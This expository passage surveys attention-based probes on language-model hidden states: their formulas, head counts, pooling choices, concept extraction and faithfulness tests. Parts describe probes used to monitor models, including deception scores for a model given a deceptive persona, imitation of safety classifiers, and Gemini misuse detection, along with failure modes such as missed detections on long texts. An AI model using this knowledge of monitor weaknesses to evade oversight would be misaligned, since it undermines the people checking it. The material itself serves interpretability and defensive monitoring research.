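The language model produces a hidden state xⱼ for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. For each head h, the probe learns a query qₕ and a value vector vₕ, both as long as a hidden state. The query determines the attention weights, and the value vector turns each hidden state into a single number:

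αₕⱼ = exp(qₕ · xⱼ) / Σₛ exp(qₕ · xₛ)

score = b + Σₕ Σⱼ αₕⱼ (vₕ · xⱼ)

If there are several classes, each head has one value vector per class. This is attention pooling with a linear output, so position j contributes exactly αₕⱼ(vₕ · xⱼ) through head h, as in the earlier split of a class score. Sarfati and colleagues average the hidden states before applying the linear output, which gives the same result.

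With eight heads, one output and hidden states of 2,048 numbers (as in Google's small model Gemma 2B), the probe has about 33,000 parameters, compared with 55.3 million in Lin and colleagues' Yelp model.

The linear output also makes a gain from extra heads easier to interpret. If two heads have identical attention weights, a single head with the value vector v₁ + v₂ gives the same score. A second head can therefore improve on a single head only if its attention weights differ from the first head's.

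### Hidden states that summarize the earlier text

As before, the split is exact for positions but not for words, because a token's hidden state can also carry information about other tokens. Most large language models process text from left to right, so this information can come only from earlier tokens. In "The waiter was rude", the hidden state for "rude" can carry information about "waiter", but not the reverse. In BERT, both are possible.

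*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with two texts that differ only in an opening instruction, which gives the model a deceptive persona in one and an honest persona in the other. The paper colours each token by a probe's deception score. Because the words after the instruction are the same in both texts, any difference in their colour must come from the context.

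Some of the information may also be stored at tokens that mean nothing to a reader. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) cites a finding by Tigges and colleagues that language models partly summarize sentiment at punctuation marks. A probe for restaurant reviews might therefore put most of its weight on the comma after "excellent". Edin and colleagues suspected that the medical coding models that attended to punctuation also stored information there.

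### Probes with a single head

The first known attention probe had one head and appeared in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about another method. McKenzie and colleagues then compared a single-head probe with five other ways of combining the tokens, using hidden states from the 31st of 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the probes on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets.

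Attention pooling did best on the development data, but only slightly better than averaging all tokens equally. Using only the last token did consistently poorly. On the test data, a "softmax probe" did slightly better than the attention probe. The softmax probe uses one vector both to score each token and to set its weight, so the tokens with the most evidence for the class get the most weight. A token with strong evidence against the class gets almost no weight and doesn't show up on the heat map. An attention probe sets the weights with a separate query, so it can give such a token a high weight, and the token's contribution then shows that it counts against the class.

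Averaging the tokens is the same as Wiegreffe and Pinter's baseline, which gives every token equal attention weight. By their reasoning, attention's small gain over this baseline means that McKenzie and colleagues' task hardly needs attention, so the task is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires the context of the whole conversation.

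In other studies, learned weights did worse than simple alternatives. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained single-head probes to imitate a safety classifier, and they were consistently less accurate than probes that averaged the tokens. The training data contained few examples of one class, so the heads had little opportunity to learn which tokens matter for it. Balancing the classes helped substantially, but the single-head probes were still less accurate.

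In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise properties of children's stories, such as their topic. With softmax weights, the weight was often concentrated on a single token. Averaging also worked poorly, and weights without a softmax worked best by far. But such weights can be negative and don't sum to 1. If a token has a negative weight and its hidden state counts against a topic, the token contributes in favour of that topic, so a heat map of the weights alone would be misleading.

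### Two and eight heads

The research group EleutherAI extended the attention probe to several heads in 2025. Its version also learns a position weight for each head and adds this weight times the token's position to the token's relevance score. With a position weight of 0.05, the last of 100 tokens gets about 140 times as much attention as the first if their hidden states score the same. A dark patch at the end of a heat map may therefore reflect only the position of the words. As the position weight grows, the head approaches a last-token probe.

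EleutherAI compared attention probes that had one, two or eight heads with two standard probes, one that averages all tokens and one that uses only the last. The tests used hidden states from three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. One group of datasets had 11 tasks, including news topics, biographies, banking questions and Amazon reviews with one or five stars. The other came from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a 2023 study of what individual neurons represent.

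On the first group, averaging usually beat the last token. A single attention head was sometimes better than averaging and sometimes worse, but eight heads were mostly better. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On the second group, the last token usually beat averaging, and even one attention head improved on averaging. But eight heads weren't clearly better than the last token. An eight-head probe can imitate a last-token probe almost perfectly, so training evidently doesn't always find the best weights.

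Eight heads always beat averaging when both probes used the same optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), but only in most cases when the averaging probe used one that suited it better. The gains from additional heads are still fairly good evidence that the heads attend differently, since identical heads would add nothing.

These results are not evidence that each head picks out an aspect. EleutherAI measured how widely each head spread its attention by dividing the entropy of its weights by the entropy of equal weights on all tokens, so a ratio of 1 means an even spread. The average ratio generally rose with the number of heads. If each head covered a different part of the text, one might expect the ratio to fall. In "food great service slow", for example, a single head that covers both phrases evenly has a ratio of 1, while the separate food and service heads from the earlier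 example each have a ratio of 0.73.

The rise may be partly due to initialization. EleutherAI initializes all queries to zero, so apart from the position term, every head starts with equal weights on all tokens. Some of the eight heads may have moved little from that starting point. The entropy result also doesn't rule out specialization, because an average over heads could hide two sharply focused heads among six diffuse ones.

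EleutherAI published the texts that its probes responded to most strongly, but only for single-head probes. On a set of biographies, the head attended to words related to gender. As in Pruthi and colleagues' surgeon task, such an attention map could reveal a biased classifier. A single head's map can't show whether several heads would attend to different parts of a biography, such as education and work experience.

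The removal test from the earlier section would be particularly easy here, because removing a head means subtracting its contributions from the score. A tester could remove each of the eight heads in turn without running the language model again. Finding texts labelled by aspect would be harder.

### Long texts and the highest-scoring token

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) pass each hidden state through a small network, then apply attention heads like those above. The same network processes each token separately, so it moves no information between positions, and the split of the score by position remains exact.

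These probes had trouble with long texts. Training on long texts cost 22 times as much, so Kramár and colleagues wanted probes that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones. A softmax makes this difficult because irrelevant tokens get more of the total weight as texts get longer. If ten relevant tokens score 8 points above all the others, they get 97% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 3% in one of 900,000, roughly the length of the long texts in the tests.

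To avoid this dilution, Kramár and colleagues replaced the weighted average with a maximum, in a design they call MultiMax:

score = b + Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the output of the small network for token j. Each head contributes only the value of its highest-scoring token. Another version computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest of these averages.

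The table shows how many texts each probe wrongly missed or wrongly flagged. Only the probe in the third row trained on long texts.

| Probe | Missed, short texts | Missed, long texts | False alarms, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long texts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest-scoring token per head | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
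| Best window of ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Kramár and colleagues found that the attention probe raised no false alarms on long texts and missed most of the cases it should have flagged. These results contradict their description of softmax attention's weakness as "overtriggering" on long texts, which would mean too many false alarms.

Taking the maximum fixes the misses but causes false alarms, because a longer text is more likely to contain a high-scoring token for any given head. With 20 heads, the false alarm rate on long texts was 82.14%. The window version is a good compromise, since a single high-scoring token has less effect on an average over ten tokens.

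Taking a maximum makes the explanation much shorter. The score is the sum of one number per head. Each number comes from a single token, and every other position contributes zero, so a display could list only the chosen tokens with their exact contributions.

But the list can leave out evidence almost as strong as what it includes. Suppose a head scores "excellent" at 3.0 and "delicious" at 2.9. The explanation attributes the full 3.0 to "excellent", but removing that hidden state would lower the score by only 0.1. The list correctly shows how the probe computed its score, but a reader could easily conclude that the prediction depends on one word.

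This design handles evidence against a class less well. In a left-to-right model, adding text to the end does not change the earlier hidden states, so each head's maximum can rise but never fall. If a review begins with "The pizza was excellent", no later complaint can lower its score for the positive class. A review classifier of this kind would need a separate score for the negative class, and the explanation would have to show both scores.

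The heads also no longer have queries, which tied them to aspects in the four-word example. In that example, the output weights for the positive class were (0, 1) for the food head and (0, 1.5) for the service head. If the heads use these weights as value vectors and take the maximum, both select "great", and the positive score is 2 + 3 = 5. "Slow" has no effect, although the attention version gave the same text a score of −0.45.

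A head can still specialize in service, but only if one hidden state contains both the opinion and its subject. The hidden state for "slow" can contain both in "service slow", but in "slow service" only the hidden state for "service" or a later word can. A service head would therefore have to attend to a different word depending on the order.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also found that scoring a text by its highest-scoring token worked worse than scoring it by its last token in all six cases it tested, including sentiment reviews. But the paper fitted its probe to last tokens and then applied it to every token, so the result is weak evidence about heads trained to use a maximum.

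### Looking for concepts inside the hidden states

If a single hidden state summarizes much of the text, one can look for concepts in that state instead of assigning them to heads. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) does this to explain a language model already adapted to a classification task. It uses ClassifSAE, a version of the sparse autoencoder that Wu and colleagues used on medical codes.

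1. It takes one hidden state per text, from the token just before the label (or from BERT's classification token).
2. The autoencoder approximates this hidden state by a sum of at most ten active features.
3. A small classifier learns to reproduce the language model's predicted label from a subset of the features, which pushes the features relevant to the task into that subset. These become the concepts.
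4. A penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than 10% of the texts in a training batch.

Le Bail and colleagues compared this method with four others, including an ordinary sparse autoencoder, on seven language models and four datasets (news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment). Each method extracted 20 concepts. The table gives averages over the datasets, first for BERT and then for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

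| Method | Label unchanged | Label flips | Coherence | Texts in which a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5%, 89.2% | 6.6%, 2.4% | 0.25, 0.39 | 38%, 25% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3%, 98.3% | 29.7%, 7.3% | 0.18, 0.10 | 39%, 61% |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 97.4%, 88.9% | 2.0%, 16.0% | 0.31, 0.07 | 20%, 42% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7%, 96.4% | 9.9%, 17.6% | 0.45, 0.37 | 10%, 10% |

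"Label unchanged" is how often the language model keeps its prediction when the concept-based approximation replaces the hidden state. "Label flips" is how often removing one concept changes the label of a text in which that concept was active. Coherence measures the similarity in meaning among texts that activate the same concept, according to a separate sentence encoder.

ClassifSAE's concepts were the most coherent for six of the seven language models. Le Bail and colleagues say this was true for all seven, but ConceptSHAP scored slightly higher on Llama. HI-Concept's concepts had more influence on the label in six of the seven models, as expected, since HI-Concept trains for influence directly. Its concepts are also active in many more texts, so they are probably broader. The coherence scores partly reflect this difference in the number of texts, since a small group of texts is more likely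 to be alike than a large one.

Label flips test faithfulness more directly than keyword lists. But ClassifSAE takes a single token's hidden state as input, so it can't show which words activated a concept. A concept for complaints about service might be active in our restaurant review without any link to "waiter" or "rude". Le Bail and colleagues note that methods linking such concepts to both the input sentence and the output are still rare.

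Attention probes have the opposite gap, because they show which positions they weight but not what those positions represent. One could combine the two by training a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of all tokens and splitting each position's contribution by feature, as in the medical coding example.

However, sparse features don't guarantee a better classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on 113 two-class tasks by adding classifiers built on them to a set of five standard methods and using validation data to choose a method for each task. The sparse features won on 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average performance on the test data. They also didn't help when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. An early advantage on tasks that require several tokens disappeared after the team improved the standard methods. EleutherAI notes that adding an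 attention probe lowered the share of tasks on which sparse features won.

### Testing a probe's heat map

No published work appears to have tested directly whether an attention probe's weights are faithful. Two papers from 2026 examine related properties of other probes. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) studies probes that identify the relation a text expresses, such as that between a person and a birthplace. It scores how much each token contributed to a prediction and compares these scores with how typical each token is of the predicted relation. The average rank correlation was only 0.095 to 0.115, so the probes don't seem to rely mainly on telltale words. But the low correlation could also mean that the method identifies the wrong tokens.

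*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures the share of informative tokens that a probe fails to score above its threshold. A high share suggests that the probe responds to only a few keywords. This measure is close to recall against tokens marked by humans, and therefore to plausibility.

Sarfati and colleagues came closer to testing dependence, but they tested the probes' output rather than their attention weights. They removed news articles from a forecasting model's input, or added misleading ones, and ran the model again. Changes in the probes' output had a correlation of 0.57 with changes in the forecast, and the probes predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. The probes appear to respond to evidence that affects the model's forecast, but this doesn't show that their attention weights would point to the right article.

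A test of the attention weights would have to distinguish what affects the probe's label from what affects the language model's output. A probe may detect a complaint about the service in a review even if the complaint has no effect on the language model's reply. The probe's heat map could then explain the label faithfully but mislead readers about the reply.

The contributions already show which hidden states mattered to the probe, but not which words those hidden states reflect. Swapping words tests this better than deleting them, because it leaves the text natural. A tester could change "rude" to "kind" in many reviews, rerun the language model, and record how much of the change in the score passes through each head and position. If the change appears mostly at the full stop, the heat map needs a second step that traces the full stop back to "rude". The tester should also repeat this for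 several separately trained probes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* shows attention weights averaged over three training runs, and an average can look stable even if each run attended to different tokens.
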